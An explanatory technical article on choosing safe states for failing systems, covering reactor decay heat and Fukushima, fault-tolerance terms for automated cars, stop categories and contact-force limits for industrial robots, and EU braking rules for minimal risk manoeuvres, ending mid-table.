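# Safe States for AI-Controlled Machines and Financial Systems: What Counts as Safe, and When Stopping Is Not Enough

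## What a safe state is and how one is chosen

A safe state is a condition in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. Designers choose one in advance for any machine that could fail while it is still able to hurt someone. The same idea applies to programs that trade securities or manage loans, where the harm is mostly financial. In the simplest cases, the safe state is "off". A saw, for example, is safe once its blade has stopped. But a nuclear reactor still needs cooling after shutdown, because its fuel keeps producing heat and will melt unless that heat is removed. Automated vehicles, robots and trading programs fall between these two cases, so much of the work of planning for their failure is determining when stopping is enough.

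Some writers call a safe state a "safe harbour state", though "safe harbour" can also mean legal protection from liability or a roadside refuge for broken-down cars.

### What a reactor keeps doing after shutdown

Fission splits heavy atoms into unstable fragments, and the fragments decay at their own pace whatever happens to the chain reaction. Gupta and Forget (2026), in *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC*, write the resulting heat as a sum over every kind of unstable nucleus in the core:

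P(t) = Σ λᵢ Qᵢ Nᵢ(t)

Here Nᵢ is the amount of nuclide i still present, λᵢ is the rate at which it decays, and Qᵢ is the recoverable energy from each decay. The sum has no term for the reactor's controls, so once the chain reaction has ended, the total falls only as time passes.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992), a chapter of a training handbook, puts decay heat at roughly 7% of the reactor's previous power immediately after shutdown, about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. For a large reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts (MW), that is about 210, 60 and 30 MW. *Behavior of Spent LWR Fuel Decay Heat* (Yoshida, 2021) gives somewhat lower figures, 6.5% at shutdown and a tenth of that after eight hours, but its curve omits heat from plutonium and other heavy elements. By either estimate, hours after shutdown the core still produces many megawatts.

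Decay heat falls quickly at first and then slowly, because a real core holds hundreds of nuclides with different half-lives, and the slow ones dominate once the quick ones have gone. An engineer who relied on a single short half-life would turn off the cooling far too soon. The handbook also offers a rough approximation in which all the heat halves over one fixed period. Its example uses a half-life of one hour and a reactor that had been running at 120 MW, which leaves 8.4 MW of decay heat at shutdown. After twelve hours, the formula gives 8.4 × (1/2)¹² MW, or about 2 kilowatts. The handbook's own rule of thumb, 1% of operating power after a day, gives 1.2 MW, nearly 600 times as much.

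Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 is the standard case of a shutdown that worked but was not enough. According to the National Research Council's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2014), Units 1 to 3 shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as designed, and cooling ran normally until the tsunami began to arrive some 41 minutes later and flooded generators, switchgear and batteries. Unit 1 lost its cooling within about an hour, and core damage followed an estimated 4 to 7 hours after shutdown. Unit 3 kept a working battery, and two emergency cooling systems ran one after the other for about 36 hours, with core damage at 36 to 40 hours. In Unit 2, one such system seems to have run for about 70 hours, and core damage came at 75 to 85 hours. All three reactors shut down the same way, but the longer cooling lasted, the later the core was damaged.

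A *passive stop* ends a system's activity by removing power or permission to act, with no further control afterwards. An *active fallback* is continued control, usually by a simpler controller, that brings the system to a safe state or holds it there. The saw needs only a passive stop, but the reactors at Fukushima needed both. Nuclear engineers use "passive" in another sense. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* describes newer designs that cool the core by convection or gravity, without electrical power. The association, an industry body, says such a design would have averted the Fukushima accident. This kind of cooling is called passive because it needs no power or command, but it keeps protecting the core after shutdown, which a passive stop alone does not do.

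### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Engineers also need terms for how a system behaves after part of it fails, but they use the existing terms inconsistently. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reviews the automotive literature and finds many publications that use "fail-safe" or "fail-operational" without defining either term. Other publications define them, but the definitions conflict. Some call a car "fail-operational" if it can reach the roadside with reduced function, while others reserve the term for a car that keeps driving normally.

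Their repair starts from the definition given above, that a system in a safe state "does not pose an unreasonable risk". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and "unreasonable" implies a threshold above which people no longer accept the risk and the system is unsafe. They take these terms from ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems. That standard defines harm as injury to people, not damage to property, so anyone who applies the definition to a trading program has to widen it to include financial loss and say how much loss is unreasonable.

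For each combination of faults, f, they then ask whether the system stays in a safe state, whether it still performs its specified function and, if it does, how its available performance, pₐ, compares with the performance, p, of a fault-free system. They combine the first two answers into a single number, o(f).

| Regime | o(f) | Behaviour under the fault combination f |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | 1 | Safe, performs its function, pₐ ≥ p |
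| Fail-degraded | 1 | Safe, performs its function, pₐ < p |
| Fail-safe | 0 | Safe, gives up its function |
| Fail-unsafe | −1 | Cannot maintain a safe state |

Their worked example is a car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels, which two electric motors, A and B, turn together. Suppose the car needs up to 100 units of steering torque. Motor A develops a fault, and a protective mechanism stops it from applying any torque. Motor A counts as fail-safe because it no longer steers but does not work against motor B. How the steering as a whole is classified depends on how much torque B can supply alone. If B can supply 100 units, the steering is fail-operational. If B can supply only 70, the steering is fail-degraded if 70 is enough to drive safely and fail-unsafe if it is not, even though motor A failed in the way its designers intended.

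So a component's safe state does not guarantee that the machine around it is safe. Stolte and colleagues report a related point from the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, that a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer that controls it. If a processor halts while steering a lorry, the processor is in a well-defined condition, but the lorry may not be.

A fail-safe machine does not have to switch off when something fails. Stolte and colleagues describe Safe Halt, an emergency system from a German research project that takes over when an automated car's normal driving software fails and drives the car along an emergency path to a stop. The car has abandoned its trip, so o(f) = 0 and the label is fail-safe, but it stopped by active fallback, with Safe Halt steering and braking all the way.

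A label also holds only for the faults that the designers considered. Car makers regularly assume that faults occur one at a time, but a single combination of faults they did not cover is enough to invalidate a claim about the whole system. The Fukushima operators faced such a combination. According to the National Research Council, their emergency procedures did not cover the loss of all alternating and direct current together, and depended on the control-room instruments still working.

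### Why a stopped car may still be unsafe

After a failure, an automated vehicle usually ends in the *minimal risk condition*, the stopped condition it reaches when it cannot continue its trip. The driving that takes it there is called the minimal risk manoeuvre. The standards differ on whether this condition is the same as a safe state, and Stolte and colleagues describe how they differ.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that come from the limits of a design rather than from a broken part. A draft of the standard equates the safe state of ISO 26262 with the minimal risk condition. ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving, separates the two. It defines a safe state as an operating mode that is "reasonably safe", and a minimal risk condition as a condition to which the system or its user may bring the vehicle "in order to reduce the risk of a crash". On that reading, a car can carry out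 its manoeuvre as designed, reach its minimal risk condition, and still pose too much risk.

What a manufacturer has to prove depends on whether "minimal risk condition" and "safe state" mean the same thing. Risk is minimal when it is lower than in the car's other options, so stopping in a live lane may well qualify if the alternative is driving on with failed sensors. A state is safe only if it meets a threshold, which even the best available option can fail to do. If the two terms mean the same thing, the manufacturer only has to show that the car will reach its minimal risk condition. Otherwise, it must also show that the risk of a car standing in that place, at that hour, with that traffic around it, is acceptable.

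ISO/TR 4804 has the stronger position here. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) state that stopping does not necessarily reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They cite an earlier study by several of the same researchers, which simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The researchers varied the braking strength and the reaction time of the driver behind, and concluded that, on their assumptions, straight-line braking could be considered unsafe. Because the study simulated only one situation, it cannot show how often stopping is dangerous, but one plausible counterexample is enough to show that the two terms are not equivalent.

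Stolte and colleagues take the same position, although their Safe Halt example relies on the point they had questioned. They call the stopped car fail-safe on the assumption that its minimal risk condition has been proven to be a safe state, and they acknowledge in a footnote that proving this for a given operating area requires further research.

### Five questions for choosing a safe state

Designers can largely determine which state to pick by answering the five questions below. A definition with a threshold is not enough to make that choice. The questions are a synthesis of the cases and definitions in this section, and no standard prescribes them in this form.

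1. What remains when action ends? It may be momentum, a raised weight, energy in a spring or a hot core, an open position in a market (assets held or owed whose value keeps changing), or a duty to somebody who was relying on the system.
2. Who bears it? The people at risk after a stop are often not the ones who chose it. Stolte and colleagues note that when an automated car pulls over, other road users may have to adapt, and that nobody can judge a safe state without considering the neighbouring systems.
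3. How long does the state stay safe? Unit 2 at Fukushima was holding for about three days, and then it was not.
4. Can the system reach the state with the parts that have failed? A plan that needs the broken component is no plan. One emergency generator at Fukushima Daiichi survived because it was air-cooled and stood above the flood, and it went on to supply both Unit 5 and Unit 6.
5. What is the next-best state, if the chosen one turns out to be beyond reach?

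The cost of getting to a state and the cost of staying in it can pull in opposite directions. A crude way to compare candidates is to add them:

R = R(transition) + r × T

where R(transition) is the risk of the move itself, r is the risk per minute once the system is there, and T is the number of minutes until someone resolves the situation. The formula treats r as constant, which is often false, but it does force the designer to put a figure on T.

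For a robot arm in a factory, stopping with the power off is usually safe. Just after the power is cut, the arm is still moving, and its weight and that of any heavy part in the gripper can injure a worker standing nearby. Spring-loaded brakes clamp shut when the current fails, without needing a working computer, and can hold the arm in place for days. But if the arm has pinned a worker against a fixture, holding it there prolongs the injury. The next-best state is then one in which a colleague can push the arm away by hand.

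Choosing a safe state is harder for a car on a motorway. At 120 km/h it covers 33 metres every second, so it needs enough working sensors and actuators to keep steering and braking until it stops. Once stationary, it is exposed to traffic from behind, which puts both its passengers and the people in that traffic at risk. In an example with invented numbers, stopping in the lane adds 1 unit of risk plus 2 per minute spent there, while reaching the hard shoulder adds 3 units plus 0.1 per minute. The lane is then the better choice only if help comes within about 63 seconds. Help won't come that quickly on a motorway, so the shoulder is better, provided the car can still change lanes. If it can't, slowing gradually in the lane with the hazard lights on may be the best option left.

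For a trading program, a passive stop is quick and physically harmless. A kill switch can block new orders and cancel pending ones, but the firm still owns whatever the program has already bought. If that is $50 million of shares and the price falls by 2%, the firm loses $1 million without sending another order. The loss falls first on the firm, then possibly on its clients and lenders. Unlike decay heat, which shrinks on a known schedule, an open position can become more dangerous the longer the firm holds it. Reducing the position requires a working market connection and a correct record of what the firm holds, which a faulty program may have corrupted. The next-best state might be to have a person hedge through another broker, using an independent copy of the record.

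### When the controller is a learned model

All of this assumes that a person or a system notices the failure. In conventional controllers, failures are often easy to notice because a sensor goes dead or a processor stops responding. A learned model, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules written by a programmer, can be badly wrong while every component works. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, gives the example of an autonomous device whose camera system does not recognise glass as an obstacle. No component has failed, and the output may look normal. The guideline's remedy is to use pressure sensors, separate from the model, that stop the device when it meets resistance.

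The glass door is a problem for the taxonomy too. Its regimes sort behaviour by fault combination, and Stolte and colleagues say that the regimes presume a sufficient specification and a full account of the technology's limits. If a model has never learned about glass, there is no fault combination f to look up. The definition of a safe state still applies because it does not mention faults. A device rolling towards a pane of glass is not in a safe state, whatever its diagnostics report.

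When a monitor does catch an error, the system must choose between riding it out and stopping. Poretschkin and colleagues illustrate the choice with a self-driving car whose object detector suddenly becomes too uncertain about where an object is. The car may disregard those detections for a short while if the last trustworthy distance was large enough for its speed; otherwise it should, for example, brake at once. For a stationary object, "large enough" means at least

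d = v × t + v² / (2a)

with v the speed, t the time spent waiting for a better reading and a the braking deceleration. At 30 metres per second, one second of patience uses up 30 metres, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 75. The car can afford to wait only if the object was more than 105 metres away.

Developers following the catalogue should specify in advance, for each route to a fail-safe state, the conditions that trigger it, the longest acceptable delay and the maximum acceptable damage during the transition. The damage limit is there because the fallback can itself do harm. Where it might, developers must show that they considered different strategies and chose the one that does the least damage.

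The fallback also must not depend on the model it replaces, which is hard to arrange. Safe Halt meets this requirement only partly. It has its own perception system to look for obstacles, but the normal driving software supplies the emergency path and the maximum speed for each stretch of it. If that software had misread the road before it failed, the path would contain the same mistake, and Safe Halt could slow down for an obstacle on the path but could not choose a better one. The switch to Safe Halt also depends on the reported health of the subsystems, and a model that is wrong with high confidence may still be reported as fully healthy.

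Brettin and colleagues describe a version of the trap that involves no hidden error. An automated car reaches roadworks that its software cannot handle, and a remote human driver takes over to steer it through. Halfway along, the connection drops. The car cannot safely fall back on its own driving software, because the roadworks are still beyond what that software can handle. They argue that the decision on where such a car may drive should depend on whether it can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre there, using a system built only for that purpose. If that system could not bring the car to an acceptable stop among the roadworks, the car should not go in, even if the connection is good at the entrance.

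## Cutting power and limiting energy in industrial robots

A factory robot arm is usually safe with its power off, once its brakes are holding it still. But it first has to slow down from full speed, and it may come to rest on someone's hand. Engineers therefore specify how the arm stops, how much force it may exert on a person, and how close people may come while it moves.

### Three ways to stop an arm

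IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop is passive because it removes power from the motors immediately. A category 1 stop begins as an active fallback, with the motors powered while they slow the arm, and ends as a passive stop when the power is removed once the arm is still. A category 2 stop also slows the arm under control but leaves the power on afterwards, so control is active throughout.

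When power to a moving robot arm is cut, inertia keeps each axis turning, so the brakes have to engage at the same moment, according to Doosan Robotics' manual page *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction*. Each joint then brakes as fast as it can, regardless of the others, and Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns that the arm may leave its programmed path. It could then hit a fixture or worker that the path curved around. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path while it slows.

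| Category | Moving arm | Held load | Axis under gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brakes stop each joint separately, perhaps off the path | Falls if the gripper needs power and loses it too; hard braking can also shake it loose | Sags until its brake grips |
| 1 | Motors slow it along the path | Rides out a smoother stop, but can still fall when the power goes | Motor carries the weight until the brake takes over |
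| 2 | Motors slow it along the path | Stays in the gripper | Motor carries the weight for as long as power and controller work |

If a brake takes a tenth of a second to grip and nothing else resists the fall, a vertical axis drops about 5 cm and reaches 1 metre per second. Friction in the gearbox usually makes the drop smaller.

Category 1 looks better in every respect except that it needs a working controller. Universal Robots uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related part of the controller has a fault, since a controller without accurate joint positions cannot steer the joints along a path. Designers can partly combine the two by adding a separate circuit that starts a timer when a controlled stop begins and cuts the power when the time runs out, whether or not the arm has slowed.

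Robot makers leave some of this choice to the buyer. According to ABB's *Safety manual for robot*, buyers can use either category for emergency stops, which a person triggers, and for protective stops, which a sensor such as a light curtain can trigger. ABB's manual for the IRB 2600 arm lists category 0 as the default for emergency stops but category 1 as preferred. Brake wear may be one reason. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* advises users to avoid category 0 unless they have no alternative, because it can wear out the joint brakes.

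After a category 2 stop, the arm could start again, so a safety function has to monitor the joints and cut the power if they move. BSI's *Robotics* (2025) has a clause on this "monitored-standstill". The document is the British edition of ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for industrial robot installations.

### How fast an arm may be moving when it touches someone

Factories traditionally kept people and moving robots apart with fences. Where people and robots share a space, designers can instead limit the arm's speed and force so that a collision does no more than a set amount of harm. This method is called power and force limiting. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, set the limits, and ISO 10218-2:2025 has absorbed most of its content. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the contact limits passed unchanged into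 Annex M of the new standard. BSI lists that annex as "informative", which means it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

The limits are forces, but a designer has to program a speed. To convert one into the other, Zanella and colleagues treat the arm as a single mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k. The spring shortens until both masses move at the same speed. Momentum does not change, so that common speed is

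v* = m_R v / (m_R + m_H)

Subtracting the kinetic energy at that moment from the energy at the start gives the amount that has gone into the spring:

E = ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ is the reduced mass. A spring pressed with force F stores F²/(2k), so setting F to the largest permitted force F_max gives the highest permitted speed:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

The force peaks at the moment of greatest compression, so the limit is the same whether the arm then bounces off or keeps pushing the person along. ISO/TS 15066 derives the same formula by assuming a collision with no bounce, but Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary.

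For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 allows 140 N in a sustained squeeze and twice that, 280 N, in a brief impact. It gives the chest a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. The robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus its payload, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load counts as 15 kg. The reduced mass is then 15 × 40 / 55 = 10.9 kg, and the permitted speed is

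280 / √(10.9 × 25,000) ≈ 0.54 m/s

At that speed, the chest absorbs about 1.6 joules, roughly the energy of an apple that has fallen one metre.

Zanella and colleagues computed such speeds for a lighter arm, with an effective mass of about 5.5 kg. Their results for the face, back, abdomen and pelvis match those calculated from the values in ISO/TS 15066 to within about 1%. For the chest, they report 0.88 m/s, while the inputs above give 0.80 m/s. They do not list their chest inputs, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

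The same model shows why an arm cannot rely on stopping after it detects contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes early designs that did this by monitoring changes in motor current. The force peaks after (π/2)√(μ/k), which is 33 milliseconds in the chest example. A brake that takes 100 milliseconds to grip would engage only after the peak, so the arm must already be moving slowly enough when it touches someone.

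Three of the inputs may be unreliable, starting with the robot's mass. The effective mass of a real arm depends on its posture and the direction of the impact. The half-the-mass rule is therefore often too cautious, but in some postures it underestimates the mass and permits a dangerous speed.

Contact area also matters, because 280 N is more harmful through the corner of a bracket than through a padded elbow. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, explain that the pressure limit lets the permitted force rise in proportion to the contact area until it reaches the force limit, where it stays. The specification's pressure limit for the breastbone is 120 N/cm² in a squeeze and 240 N/cm² in an impact, so an impact may reach the full 280 N only if the contact covers at least 1.2 cm². Zanella and colleagues write that doubling the area doubles the permitted speed, but under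 these limits that holds only for small areas.

The calculation also assumes that the person can recoil. Someone with their back to a wall cannot, which is equivalent to the chest having infinite mass. The reduced mass is then the robot's full 15 kg, the 140 N limit applies, and the permitted speed drops to 0.23 m/s. ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for this case but leaves the recoil in the formula, which gives 0.27 m/s. Zanella and colleagues argue that the specification may therefore understate the risk, most of all for the neck, arms and hands.

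A designer who does not know which part of the body the arm might hit has to assume the face. That limits the lighter arm to 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if the face could be clamped. If the robot could determine that it would hit only the abdomen, and that the person could recoil, it could move at about 1.7 m/s on average.

### Where the pain limits came from

According to the web page *Medical/biomechanical requirements* of the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), its research institute compiled the first limits from injury data in the literature. Researchers at the University of Mainz then slowly pressed a small probe against 100 adults at 29 points on the body and recorded when the pressure became painful. Those tests produced the pressure limits for clamping. The force limits for blunt contact, including the chest limit, still came from the literature, as did the stiffness values. Behrens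 and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, state that nobody had ever verified either set in experiments on people.

*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) describes tests that the Fraunhofer Institute in Magdeburg ran between 2015 and 2019 on 112 volunteers, at 28 points on the body. For clamping, an operator turned a crank that pushed a rod against the body. For impacts, the researchers swung a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg, a little faster each time, until the volunteer reported slight pain. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they would not tense their muscles before the blow. Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle as too dangerous, so Behrens and Pliske estimated its limits from those for the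 jaw.

From these tests, Behrens and Pliske propose limits of 110 N for an impact on the breastbone and 120 N for the pectoral muscle, far below the 280 N in ISO/TS 15066. The highest of their 39 readings for a blunt impact on the breastbone was 240 N. For the pectoral muscle, which they tested only in men, the highest of 19 was 220 N. So every recorded pain threshold on the chest was below the force the specification allows. When even the fastest swing did not hurt, they recorded the force of that swing, so a few true thresholds may be higher than recorded.

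Even the new limits, which are described as the onset of pain, are less protective than they sound. Behrens and Pliske followed ISO/TS 15066 and set each limit at the third quartile of the pain thresholds, so in about three quarters of the measurements, pain began at or below the limit.

Behrens and Pliske found, however, that the forces that hurt were well below those that cause severe injury, and the volunteers' insurer did not have to settle any claims. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han et al., 2022) measured both where pain began and the most that people could bear. Pain began below the specification's limits, but the most that people could bear was above them, and very few of those who reached that point had even minor bruises. The 280 N limit is therefore a poor estimate of where pain begins, but the tests do not show that it lets robots injure people.

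The rule that an impact may be twice as forceful as a squeeze also fits the measurements poorly. Behrens and Pliske found a ratio of 1.2 at the breastbone, 2.0 at the pectoral muscle and up to 2.8 at a finger joint, so the rule allows too much impact force on some parts of the body and is stricter than necessary for others.

Changing only the force limits would create new errors, because the formula also uses stiffness. Behrens and Zimmermann measured a stiffness of 25.6 N/mm at the breastbone, close to the specification's value for the chest, but only 9.0 N/mm at the pectoral muscle. Under the new figures, the 15 kg arm could move at 0.21 m/s where it might hit the breastbone and 0.38 m/s where it might hit the muscle, though the old stiffness would reduce the muscle value to 0.23 m/s. Because the arm could hit either place, the lower limit would apply, and its permitted speed would fall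 from 0.54 to 0.21 m/s.

The Magdeburg researchers also reject the Mainz pressure limits. They repeated the clamping tests on 11 people with the same kind of device and measured similar forces but much lower pressures, which suggests that the two teams measured or analysed pressure differently. Eleven people is a small sample compared with the 100 in the Mainz study, but Behrens and Pliske point to a South Korean study with results like theirs. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park and colleagues, 2019) tested 90 men at 15 points on the body.

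None of this changed the 2025 standard. DGUV says the standards committees have the new results and will consider them in the next revision. The old specification had warned readers to expect its values to change.

### Keeping the arm away from people

Force limiting slows an arm even when the nearest person is across the room. The alternative, speed and separation monitoring, lets the arm move fast while sensors track the people around it, and stops the arm before anyone can reach it. Some systems combine the two by switching to force limiting when a person comes close.

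The protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which the arm can still stop in time. With constant speeds for the person and, until it brakes, the arm, the formula in ISO/TS 15066 is

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and S_s is the distance it covers while stopping. C allows for how far a person's hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

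Suppose the arm moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly to a stop in another 0.4, covering 0.2 m. If the sensors do not measure the person's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 m/s. With 0.2 m for C and the two position errors together, the distance is

1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 m

A longer stopping time increases the required separation distance because both the person and the arm keep moving while the arm brakes. Each extra tenth of a second adds 16 cm for the person and 5 cm for the arm. The designer therefore needs the stopping time for the heaviest load and the most extended posture, and for the category of stop that the sensors trigger. BSI lists the ISO 10218-2:2025 annex on this distance as "normative", so it is a requirement, unlike the pain limits.

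### When a halted arm is still dangerous

According to Park and colleagues, clamping and squeezing are the most common injuries from industrial robots. Stopping the robot can prolong both. If an arm presses a person's chest against a wall with 280 N, it compresses the chest by about 11 mm, and if the brakes then lock, the squeeze continues. The doubled limit for impacts lasts only half a second, as *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) explains for the back of the hand, and after that the lower limit applies. If the chest is modeled as a spring, the arm would have to back off by about 6 mm to reduce the force to 140 N. Real tissue relaxes a little under pressure, but designers should not rely on this.

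A robot that has clamped someone should back away before its power is cut. It can do this if its controller detects the clamp and its motors still work. In the Magdeburg pain tests, the clamping device's rod recoiled as soon as a volunteer signalled pain. Once the power is off, somebody has to release the brakes by hand, so ABB's emergency stop disconnects everything except the manual brake-release circuits. Rescuers have to support the arm first, because a joint without its brake can drop onto the person they are trying to free.

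Ideally, no gap around the arm is narrow enough to trap someone. Where such a gap has to remain, COVR's test protocol *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (peak pressure)* (2021) describes how to measure the force and pressure on a body part caught between the robot and an obstacle.

Whether a robot drops its load when the power fails depends more on the gripper than on the arm. A suction cup or an electromagnet may let go, and a 5 kg part that falls one metre lands with 49 joules of energy, about 30 times the limit for the chest in the worked example. A gripper that closes by spring force keeps its hold without power. A suction gripper can use a valve that seals in the vacuum, though leaks limit how long that lasts, and an electromagnet can have a backup battery. Designers can also keep the gripper's supply separate from the circuit that stops the arm, and route heavy parts low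 and away from people. But a gripper that holds on without power is dangerous if it has closed on someone's fingers, so it also needs a manual release.

Tools can stay dangerous long after the arm has stopped. A soldering tip at 350 °C in a 20 °C room takes about 12 minutes to cool to 50 °C, if the difference between its temperature and the room's shrinks by 90% every 11.5 minutes. A blade stays just as sharp, and an edge touching 0.01 cm² of skin reaches the specification's pressure limit for the breastbone at 2.4 N, about the weight of a large apple. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots asks whether a force-limited robot handling a knife is an acceptable application. ISO 10218-2:2025 does not use the term "collaborative robot", because only the whole application, including the tool and the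 workpiece, can qualify as collaborative.

A blade needs a sheath that springs shut without power, or a guard that keeps people out of reach. A hot tool needs a heat shield, or a controlled stop in which the arm first puts the tool into a covered holder. If neither is possible, the cell door should stay locked until a sensor shows that the tool has cooled.

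## Braking gently and choosing where a vehicle stops

An automated car stops wherever the road and its still-working equipment allow, with other traffic around it, whereas a robot arm stops inside a cell that its designers know in advance. From motorway speed, the car may need more than 150 metres to stop. Regulators have set a figure for how hard it should brake but have been much vaguer about where it should stop.

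### From trigger to standstill

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out what a fully automated vehicle must do when it cannot carry on. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and vehicles that park themselves. A minimal risk manoeuvre can start when the vehicle has a collision, has a failure that prevents it from driving, or reaches the edge of its operational design domain, which is the range of roads, weather and light that its manufacturer designed it for. Passengers can also request a stop. A fault that does not significantly affect the driving calls only for a safe response, so the vehicle need not end its trip because one of several cameras is dirty.

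Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, a car with a driver on board first prompts the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car starts the minimum-risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the prompt unless there is a severe failure.

The EU rules require a vehicle to warn its occupants and the surrounding traffic that it is about to stop, for example with its hazard lights. If the vehicle has an operator, it must also report a major failure to the operator immediately. It then brakes to a standstill in the "safest possible place", given the traffic and the road layout. If the failure has weakened the brakes or the steering, the manoeuvre must allow for that.

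Once stationary, the vehicle must not set off again until its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. Because this could leave it stranded in a bad place, the regulation lets an operator, on board or remote, ask it to move to a better spot nearby at up to 6 km/h, using whatever systems still work. The automated system still does the driving. Manufacturers may also provide manual control up to the same speed, including by remote control for someone on foot, who must stay within 10 metres of the vehicle and keep it in sight.

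If the design relies on remote operators, passengers must have an audio and video link to them. The operators need cameras that cover the inside of the vehicle and its surroundings, and they must be able to open a powered door. But these clauses set no deadline for reaching the vehicle, so manufacturers have to estimate how long it will stand there.

### Why the rules ask for gentle braking

During the manoeuvre, the vehicle should aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s², the same figure that UN Regulation 157 uses. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, which amended the EU rules in March 2026, added requirements for self-parking vehicles but did not change the braking clause. Self-parking vehicles may not exceed 30 km/h, and from that speed they can stop in under 9 metres without braking harder than 4 m/s².

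The limit matters far more at 130 km/h, the highest speed that UN Regulation 157 allows. That is 36.1 metres per second. A car that brakes at a = 4 m/s² from this speed travels

v² / (2a) = 163 m

and takes v/a = 9 seconds. Suppose another car is following at the same speed, and its driver reacts after τ = 1.5 seconds and then brakes at b = 6 m/s². The follower covers 54 metres before braking and 109 metres while braking, which also comes to 163 metres. Comparing the two totals suggests that the follower needs almost no gap at all.

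That would be a mistake, because the cars are closest while both are still moving. The gap shrinks until the follower has slowed to the speed of the car ahead, which happens after

t = bτ / (b − a) = 6 × 1.5 / 2 = 4.5 s

By then, the follower has closed in by

abτ² / (2(b − a)) = 4 × 6 × 1.5² / 4 = 13.5 m

So the follower needs a gap of at least 13.5 metres. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² instead, it stops in 81.5 metres while the follower still needs 163, so the gap has to be about 81 metres.

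| Braking of the car ahead | It stops in | It takes | Gap the follower needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 m/s² | 272 m | 15.0 s | 4.5 m |
| 4 m/s² | 163 m | 9.0 s | 13.5 m |
| 6 m/s² | 109 m | 6.0 s | 54 m |
| 8 m/s² | 82 m | 4.5 s | 81 m |

The required gap quadruples when the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, because it is then braking as hard as the follower can. At 130 km/h, a two-second gap is 72 metres, which is enough in every row except the last. A driver 50 metres behind a car that brakes at 8 m/s² would hit it with a speed difference of about 63 km/h.

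These figures assume an alert driver on a dry road. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, the gap needed behind a car braking at 4 m/s² rises from 13.5 to 37.5 metres. If the road is wet and the follower can also brake at only 4 m/s², it rises to 54 metres. A limit of 4 m/s² therefore protects most attentive followers, but it does little for a driver following too closely on a wet road.

Gentle braking also protects people inside the vehicle. For vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, the European Commission sets a stricter limit of 2.4 m/s² on combined braking and cornering acceleration, and also limits how abruptly it may change. A shuttle bus braking at this limit from 50 km/h needs 40 metres to stop, compared with 24 metres at 4 m/s². The vehicle may exceed the limit in an emergency, so standing passengers still need something to hold.

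Gentle braking also keeps the car moving for longer. If its forward sensors fail at 130 km/h, it travels 163 metres before stopping, unable to detect what is ahead. Braking at 8 m/s² would halve that distance. The EU regulation therefore allows harder braking after a "severe" failure, but its list of definitions does not include the word. In practice, the manufacturer has to judge whether the car is more likely to hit something in front or to cause a crash behind. Separate rules on emergency braking and swerving apply when the car's sensors still work and detect a person in its path.

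### What each kind of stop requires

A car can only use a stopping place that it can still reach. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of the standard ISO 23793, classifies minimal risk manoeuvres and sets minimum requirements and tests for the two simplest, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. BSI's page on the original proposal, also titled *Intelligent transport systems*, lists five types. The straight stop uses only the brakes, while the other four also use steering and end in the car's own lane, an adjacent lane, the shoulder or a parking lane. None of the five includes leaving the road altogether, by an exit or into a car park.

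The types specify only whether the car has to steer. The rest of the table follows from what each manoeuvre involves.

| Manoeuvre | Actuators | What the car has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes | Its own speed |
| In-lane stop | Brakes and steering | Lane markings or another guide to the lane, and vehicles ahead |
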